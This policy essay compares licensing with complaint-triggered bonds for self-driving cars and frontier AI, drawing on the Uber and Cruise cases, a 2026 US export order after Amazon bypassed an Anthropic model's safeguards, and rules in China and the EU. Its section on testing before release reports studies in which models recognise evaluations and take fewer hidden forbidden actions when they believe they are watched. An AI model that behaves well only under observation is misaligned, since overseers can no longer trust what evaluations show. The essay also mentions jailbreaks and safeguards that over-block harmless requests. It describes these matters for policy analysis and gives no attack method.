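On December 14, 2016, Uber began a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without a testing permit. The permit cost $150 (Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*), and 20 other manufacturers were already testing under the state's rules (The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*). Uber argued that it did not need a permit because a person in each car was always monitoring the system. Two days after the launch,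 it again refused to apply (Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016)).

The DMV ended the dispute on December 21 by revoking the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. The agency said Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). Uber stopped its test the same day and said it was looking for somewhere else to use the cars (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). The next day Arizona welcomed the company. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing".

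The DMV acted on its own within a week, without having to wait for an injury. It could do so because Uber's cars needed registration like any other cars.

Uber could easily pay $150 and insure itself for $5 million, but it may have cared more about the reporting rules. A permit holder had to report crashes and the occasions when a human or the system switched off automatic driving. Under a bond on complaint, Uber could have kept driving in San Francisco until somebody showed cause for fear. Instead, the permit rule helped send the cars to Arizona, which had fewer requirements. This protected Californians but moved some of the risk to people in Arizona. Uber later returned to California, and by March 2018 it was testing in San Francisco as well as Arizona, Pittsburgh and Toronto.

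### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed the label.

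The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. The human operator, who was supposed to take over, had spent about a third of the drive looking down. Police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show on her phone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

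Before that night, outsiders had little reason to complain. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Most of the warning signs were inside the company, where employees could have reported them but neighbors could not see them. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. In less than a year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

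A licensing official could have asked to see the safety plan and learned that there wasn't one. Arizona collected no safety information from the companies, and its oversight committee met only twice. The NTSB found that the state's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash.

This is good evidence for asking questions before testing begins, but it does not prove that California's permit would have saved Herzberg. California required trained operators and prior testing under controlled conditions, but not a second operator. The NTSB noted in its 2019 report that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules made testing safer.

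Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Ducey suspended the company a week later, calling the death "an unquestionable failure" to put safety first (Fortune, 2018). His order therefore did not immediately change the number of test cars, but it kept Uber from resuming tests in Arizona when it chose.

A bond to guarantee compensation would have made little difference, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). Uber was cleared of criminal liability the next year (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*). If the company had been a start-up with few assets, the bond could have determined whether the family received anything. A surety that inspected the operation before guaranteeing it might also have insisted on a second operator. But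 a bond on complaint would probably have come too late, because the people who could see the danger worked for Uber.

Pennsylvania responded with a voluntary permit. Under its July 2018 guidance, a company that wanted to test above 25 miles per hour had to put a second operator in the car or give a lone operator extra training. All six companies testing there applied because they valued the state's approval. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December with two operators and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It seems a voluntary permit can get safety plans from companies that care about their reputation, but Uber might have ignored it in 2016.

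### Cruise and the missing video

San Francisco officials had complained about driverless cars for months before California acted against Cruise. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. The commission approved expansions for both Waymo and Cruise on August 10.

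Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV had no legal power to impose anything milder than suspending or revoking a permit. It had done that to only one other company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. This time it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then started again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

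The public had warned about blocked streets, but the best evidence about the crash came from the company's own cameras. Complaint systems and licenses are both weak when the company they govern controls the evidence. The DMV could at least punish the omission severely.

A bond on complaint would have been most useful in August. The city had recorded repeated obstructions, and the DMV needed an option between a request and a shutdown. If the DMV had required a $5 million bond and deducted $10,000 for each emergency vehicle that Cruise delayed, Cruise could have kept operating, with a reason to fix the problem quickly.

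By October the same bond would have mattered much less, because Cruise, which was backed by General Motors, would have lost far more than $5 million if it lost its permit. The threat of losing the permit did not lead Cruise to give a full account of the crash. It may even have encouraged concealment, since Cruise could have lost its whole business by reporting honestly. Companies are less tempted to hide accidents when the penalties for accidents are smaller and more predictable, provided that the penalty for hiding one is still severe.

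### Where the cars went

Arizona got driverless cars first. By March 2018, Waymo was running cars there with nobody behind the wheel (Randazzo, 2018, *Gov. Ducey*). In late 2019, Waymo held California's only permit for driverless testing and had not yet used it.

California's permits slowed companies down but did not keep them away. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, and in June 2026 the Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver. Companies were willing to wait because San Francisco and Los Angeles are valuable markets, and a smaller state with the same rules might have lost those companies.

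California's rules probably delayed self-driving trucks more than cars. Until April 2026 the state had no permit for self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds, and many California companies tested their trucks in states such as Texas, according to Carrier Atlas, a trade site. In FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, an industry lawyer said "ban" was too strong a word for a slow rulemaking process, but the difference hardly mattered to a company with a truck ready to test.

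Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes to the federal government from California, 435 from Arizona and 237 from Texas. Across the country, 218 crashes caused injuries, 183 of them minor, and two caused deaths. The counts depend on how far the cars drove, so they don't show which state is safest. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, but dividing California's crashes by that figure would not give a valid crash rate, because the crashes cover more companies and a longer period.

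Even accurate crash rates per mile would not isolate the effect of a state's rules. San Francisco has more pedestrians, cyclists and stopped traffic than suburban Phoenix, with its wide roads, so the same software could crash more often there. Waymo may also apply what it learns in one state to another, so strict rules in California could make its cars safer in Arizona, and early testing in Arizona could do the same in California. Companies also choose where to operate. If cautious companies accept permits and careless ones avoid them, the permit state will look safer even if its officials catch no safety problems.

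The type of crash also matters. Of the self-driving crashes reported to the California DMV from 2018 to 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions. A human driver may be at fault in such a crash, or the self-driving car in front may have braked for no good reason. Federal investigators examined Cruise over this kind of braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

### California's new rules

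In April 2026 California gave the DMV the intermediate powers it had lacked in the Cruise case. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, speed, hours or operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that their vehicles and operations are safe.

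The rules allow self-driving heavy trucks in the state, but before deployment a company must test them for a total of 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day could finish both stages in 200 days, while a start-up with one truck would need almost five and a half years at the same rate. Like a large fixed bond, the requirement is much harder on a small company. Ordinary cars need only 50,000 miles at each stage.

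The rules also carry out a 2024 law that legislators passed after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about driverless cars, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. In December 2025, before these requirements took effect, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now also report every car that gets stuck and needs a person to retrieve or drive it. The DMV had previously learned of these failures from the news and social media.

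Police officers in California can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has to pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. But the rules set no penalty for a notice, and the police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may not know if a company withholds one.

The CPUC is revising its own rules separately. In September 2026 Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed letting staff approve some routine exemptions without a commission vote (Baker (2026), in *Track 1A Decision*). Federal regulators set vehicle safety standards and collect crash reports, but states decide who may operate on their roads. California has arranged to keep receiving the crash reports if the federal government stops requiring them.

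### Why bonds can work for cars

Self-driving cars suit a bond much better than reactors do. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, so insurers and sureties have a growing record to set prices from. Most of the harm is small enough for a bond of a few million dollars to cover. It is also local, so a dispatcher or a bus driver can see which car is blocking the street and which company runs it. City officials have a reason to complain on behalf of residents who each lose only a few minutes.

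California could use such a bond to attach a financial penalty to its notices. A charge of $1,000 for every stop of two minutes or more would have cost Waymo about $1.6 million during the power cut. That is enough to make a company prepare for traffic signal outages, without taking away a service that a million riders use each month. The bond should grow with the fleet, and the DMV should keep its power to stop a company that hides evidence.

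Texas already has the complaint procedure. It could require a company to post a bond while fixing a dangerous fault, because the cars can now stay on the road during that period with no extra money at risk.

A bond on complaint is less suitable for early tests, when the public has little experience of a company's cars and the main dangers may lie in the company's training and supervision. An official should ask about those before the cars go onto public roads. The bond would also suit frontier AI models less well than deployed cars, because the models' worst harms may be rare and hard to trace to one developer.

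## Government checks on AI before release

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed something close to a license on two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. It required Anthropic to get permission before letting foreigners use them, because Amazon had complained that one model's safeguards could be bypassed. China requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The European Union lets most developers certify their own high-risk systems and accepts complaints afterward.

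### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed an executive order meant to keep testing voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners.

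Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license for releasing AI models. He also set no standard for models and no penalty for developers who did not take part. When Anthropic released its models on June 9, the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework.

### The order of June 12

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, which can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, to help them defend their own systems. Fable was for the general public, so Anthropic added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours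 attacking those safeguards before the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the government knew about the planned release and did not object.

Amazon's researchers soon got past some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

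Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. By either account, the company had less than a day's warning before a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

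Lutnick required a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night, and Lutnick told him that the goal was to take the models offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

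The table compares the order with Maine's bond on complaint.

| Part | Order of June 12, 2026 | Bond on complaint (Maine) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Private calls from companies to officials | A signed complaint, after the judge questions the complainant on oath |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A judge |
| Standard | None published | Cause to fear an injury or a breach of the peace |
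| Chance to answer | Calls with officials on the day | A defense before the judge |
| Whether the activity continues | Only with a license | Yes, once the person finds sureties |
| Appeal | To an official in the same department | To the Superior Court |
| When it ends | When the department lifts it | After a fixed term of less than a year |

Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). But the letter came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so any tests of Amazon's method must have been quick. The government has not published any.

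Amazon's complaint is more believable than an ordinary rival's because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and could lose money from a false alarm. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic in selling AI, and the other companies that called may have had less to lose. None of the complainants had to pledge counter-security, and Anthropic could not recover its losses from them if they were wrong.

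### Legal basis and appeal

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters to American chip companies about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never used one so broadly. It does not have to consult the public before sending one. Kessler said he did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, although they review ordinary license applications.

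The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

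Neither power clearly covers what Lutnick did. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but his order also shut out Canadians and Britons. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered such access.

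The department could argue that access to Fable amounts to an export, because a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

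*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would support controlling dangerous answers. To ban foreigners from getting any answers, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. The law therefore seems to support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued.

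Anthropic's right of appeal was weak. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* gives a company harmed by one of the bureau's actions 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who must give written reasons within a "reasonable time". The action stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. The rules do not mention "is informed" letters. If they do cover them, Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler, the under secretary, to overrule Lutnick, his superior.

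It could also have gone to court, where the government may show a judge classified evidence in private. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to strike down the order, but dropped the case once the models were available again (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The suit therefore never resolved whether the order was lawful.

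Members of Congress could not find out the standard either. On June 18, two Republicans and two Democrats sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide.

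### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the company's first changes inadequate. The company then made more. On June 26 Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos again without a license (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

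Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable came back the next day.

Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had found. The company says the classifier works in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work on a voluntary industry standard.

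On June 2, Trump made it voluntary for AI companies to give the government early access to their models. Four weeks later, Anthropic promised early access while trying to get two models back online. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments as a reason for lifting the controls, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The commitments cover future models as well as Fable and Mythos.

### Licensing with unknown criteria

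Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI strategy as a White House adviser, thinks the voluntary program was a licensing system from the start. He argued this in late June in *What Should Be Done*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was about to join OpenAI, which had a model awaiting release, though he wrote that the views were his own.

His main complaint was that nobody knew how to get a license. He did not think officials themselves knew what would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos. He predicted that without a standard, they would refuse every request for a general release.

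They said yes to Fable within days, so that prediction was too strong. But they still had not published a standard, and he was right that a developer could not tell in advance what would be enough. The closest thing to a rule was an official's statement to Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. A developer cannot know whether its model has reached that level if the tests are classified.

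OpenAI soon faced similar limits. At the government's request, it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners on June 26, and it gave the government their names. The company called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. In early July the wider release was still on hold, and OpenAI was talking to officials every day.

There is no public sign that OpenAI received an order like Anthropic's, and one may not have been necessary. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. A voluntary program works much like a license if the government can otherwise order a product shut down in an afternoon.

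Ball also explained that delay is expensive because a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If a model has six months at the frontier, an 18-day shutdown takes about a tenth of that time. He added that investors are paying for data centers on the assumption that developers can sell to the whole world, and that developers need large numbers of real users to learn which safeguards work.

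The first point depends on who else has to wait. If officials delayed every leading developer by 18 days, each might keep most of its time at the frontier, because its rivals would be late too. Delaying one company sends customers to its rivals, and delaying all American companies helps Chinese ones. The June order applied to one developer, so Ball's argument is stronger against it than it would be against a uniform waiting period.

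A shutdown also harms customers in a way that a delayed launch does not. Companies had already built Fable into their products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to search their sales tools and coding systems for anything that might still send requests to Fable. Legion told the court that losing the model threatened the company's survival.

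### The security case for the order

The government had good reasons to worry. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the general public. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, so a way around them could in principle give any customer the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organizations.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who previously led the administration's AI policy, said officials acted reluctantly. He said they asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access while it worked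 on the problem.

Officials had also begun to doubt Anthropic's control over Mythos. Outsiders had gained unauthorized access to it in April. Herrera and Nolan, citing a *Washington Post* report, write that the government later approved a list of 111 organizations that could use the model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was asking for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

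A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials did not mention Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware.

The argument for acting quickly is that shutting down a safe model is easier to undo than leaving a dangerous one online. Officials can restore a safe model in a few days, but attackers may use a dangerous one to find flaws in banks or power grids that take months to repair. Officials also had a reason to withhold the details, because publishing them in full could have taught other people the technique.

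But the evidence about this bypass favors Anthropic. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's reaction was out of proportion. More than 100 security researchers objected to the ban.

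An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This is a fair reply if the concern was that a better bypass might unlock Fable's stronger abilities. A weaker model can find the same flaws, but that does not show that the remaining safeguards would have kept those abilities locked. Anthropic says nobody had found a way to unlock them broadly, and that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

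What officials knew on June 12 would have justified a pause of a few days for urgent tests. Keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks without written findings is harder to justify, especially since officials could have told Anthropic the facts in a classified briefing. Nationality was also a poor way to sort dangerous users from safe ones. An American criminal could misuse the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the foreign engineers at Anthropic were among the people who could fix it.

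### Proposals for a standing system

In an essay published on June 10, two days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test AI models in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons (Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He modeled the system on the Federal Aviation Administration and also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic followed the essay with a draft bill in October.

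OpenAI published its own plan about a week before the essay. That plan also relies on an evaluator, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator could not stop a developer from going ahead with a release after a bad report.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would review models up to 30 days before release. Industry funding could pay the high salaries that AI experts command. But the reviewers would depend on the companies they review, so it would matter a great deal who could overrule them. Nuclear operators similarly fund an inspector, which had little success at the Peach Bottom plant until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it.

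In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) prefers a government agency that Congress funds directly. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly while the developer ran its own tests. If someone reported an urgent danger later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the report and could then issue a temporary order. The government would carry the burden of proof, and the order would lapse unless the agency produced written findings within 30 days.

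His agency could also match the remedy to the danger. For a narrow bypass like Amazon's, it might require only a repair and closer monitoring. California's DMV gained a similar range of powers after the Cruise case.

These checks would be difficult to staff. CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million since 2024. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, but Ball reported that its staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the spring. With so few staff, a 30-day review could take much longer, as the gun-licensing backlog in Los Angeles shows.

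Ball would instead license private auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, including when it uses unreleased models to build better ones. He would regulate the company rather than each model, because developers produce many models and may soon change them daily. The government could make certification compulsory, or reward it with protection from lawsuits. A company could write itself an easy plan, but Ball accepts this weakness for now because he thinks nobody outside the leading developers knows enough to write a better one.

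In the House, the FRONTIER Act would put a standing approval system into law. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, is closer to Ball's idea. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the new Congress begins in January.

### Registration in China

China has required a form of approval since August 2023, under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. A company that offers the public a service that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for officials' approval before a public launch, so the process is much closer to a discretionary license than to registration, which is what officials call it. Services for internal company use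 and research are exempt.

A 2024 technical standard sets fairly specific requirements for the tests. The company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, which is a useful check on safeguards that block too much.

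A Chinese developer therefore has more to prepare for than Anthropic did in June 2026. But the first category of forbidden content is threats to the political order, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Officials can still censor under clear numerical thresholds if they decide which answers count as acceptable. Their task is similar to that of the English licenser of 1662, who certified that a book contained nothing against the government.

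The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications went through a simpler local process that year because they used an already registered model. The system has evidently not stopped Chinese companies from releasing large numbers of chatbots.

The waiting time is harder to measure, since the regulator announces approvals but not refusals or filing dates. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the public on August 31, 168 days later. Part of that wait came before the rules took effect, and Baidu was improving the product in the meantime. Approval therefore delayed Baidu by at most 168 days, though a smaller company with less experience of the regulator might wait longer.

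### Self-certification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants, grading students and judging whether someone can repay a loan. The developer must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and prepare technical documents. For most of these uses, the developer then checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an independent assessment, such as medical devices.

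Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The authority can investigate, order a correction or take the system off the market. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

This is the existing AI regime closest to a bond on complaint, because most developers can start without an official's permission and outsiders can trigger a review. But the company never pledges money, so if it goes bankrupt before the authority fines it, there may be nothing to collect. The complainant pledges nothing either, though a complaint alone does not stop the system.

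These rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models such as Fable and has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission, but they do not need its approval before release. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

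### What a test before release can show

Under any of these systems, officials or developers have to predict from a limited set of tests how a model will behave with millions of users. Fable's testers had looked mainly for a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. They found none, and nobody had found one by the end of June. Amazon's narrower bypass method came to light within two days of the launch.

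CEPA, a think tank, says the government reviewed and cleared Fable, though it gave no formal approval. The case shows why a license needs a precise standard. Fable would have passed a standard requiring that no universal bypass be known, but probably no current model would pass one requiring that nobody can get around any safeguard. Security experts think all current models are vulnerable to some bypass.

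Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a way to score bypasses. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on the first two. A published rule could use scores like these, but the government would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown. It also should not leave the scoring to the company whose model could be shut down.

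Even a model that passes every test may still give dangerous help. If testers make 30,000 independent attempts to get such help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, about 1,000 of 10 million similar attempts by users would succeed. The number could be higher because real attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

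Tests can also wrongly fail safe models. An agency might review 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, with a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones. It would fail about 4.7 models a year on average, of which 3.8 would be safe, so about four out of five refusals would be mistakes. A second, more careful test would correct many of these mistakes but add delay.

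A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have become much more capable since then.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. The models they studied took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they believed that someone was testing them. A licensing office could therefore approve a model partly because of behavior that would disappear after release. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, though the company's engineers had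 deliberately programmed them to detect the tests.

This problem is worse for some dangers than for others. Testers can push a model as hard as they like to write attack code, and if it succeeds, they know it has the ability. They learn less if it fails, because the model may be holding back or they may not have found the right approach. To learn whether a model will act against its users' wishes when nobody is watching, testers have to create a situation that it can't distinguish from real use, which becomes harder as models get better at spotting tests.

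Tests before release are still worth requiring for the most capable models. They can reveal dangerous abilities before the public gets access, and officials can demand evidence that outsiders never see, as they could have done with Uber's missing safety plan. But the review should continue after a model passes. Anthropic now pays for a program through which security researchers can report new ways around Fable's safeguards. A licensing agency would need a similar program and the power to reopen its decision when a report proves serious.

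## A complaint-triggered bond for frontier AI

Nobody seems to have proposed a bond on complaint for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some reformers want AI developers to sell bonds, buy insurance or pay for any catastrophe they cause. Others have drafted or started procedures that begin with a complaint. But none of these plans would make a developer pledge money because somebody had shown cause for fear. Such a bond would have to combine parts of these plans with rules from surety laws, ship arrest and cleanup bonds, and no court has applied that combination to AI.

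### The nearest proposals

A catastrophe bond passes the risk of a disaster to investors. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Reti and Weil proposed them for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a coupon each year. If a disaster met the bond's definition, the money would go toward the losses and the investors would not get it back.

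Reti and Weil estimated that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would also want an extra return of four to six times that amount, which brings the coupon to 10% to 14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, those rates would support $350 million to $500 million of coverage. The market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Developers with better safety practices would pay less, but that depends on a risk index that nobody has built yet.

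The hard part is defining the disaster. A court award is an accurate but slow trigger. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster but may not reliably indicate a catastrophe. Reti and Weil suggested combining the two, with the event moving the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releasing it.

"AI risk bonds", another proposal from 2026, would let each developer write its own trigger before selling the bond. Auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return if the trigger was vague or the rating was poor. In the proposal's economic model, a developer can lower the return investors demand by making harm less likely or by disclosing enough to reduce their uncertainty. If investors think a payout is too likely, they won't buy the bond at any return.

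Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, would require each of the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, but that the market probably could not supply much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to create a more expensive pool of ordinary insurers if they did not.

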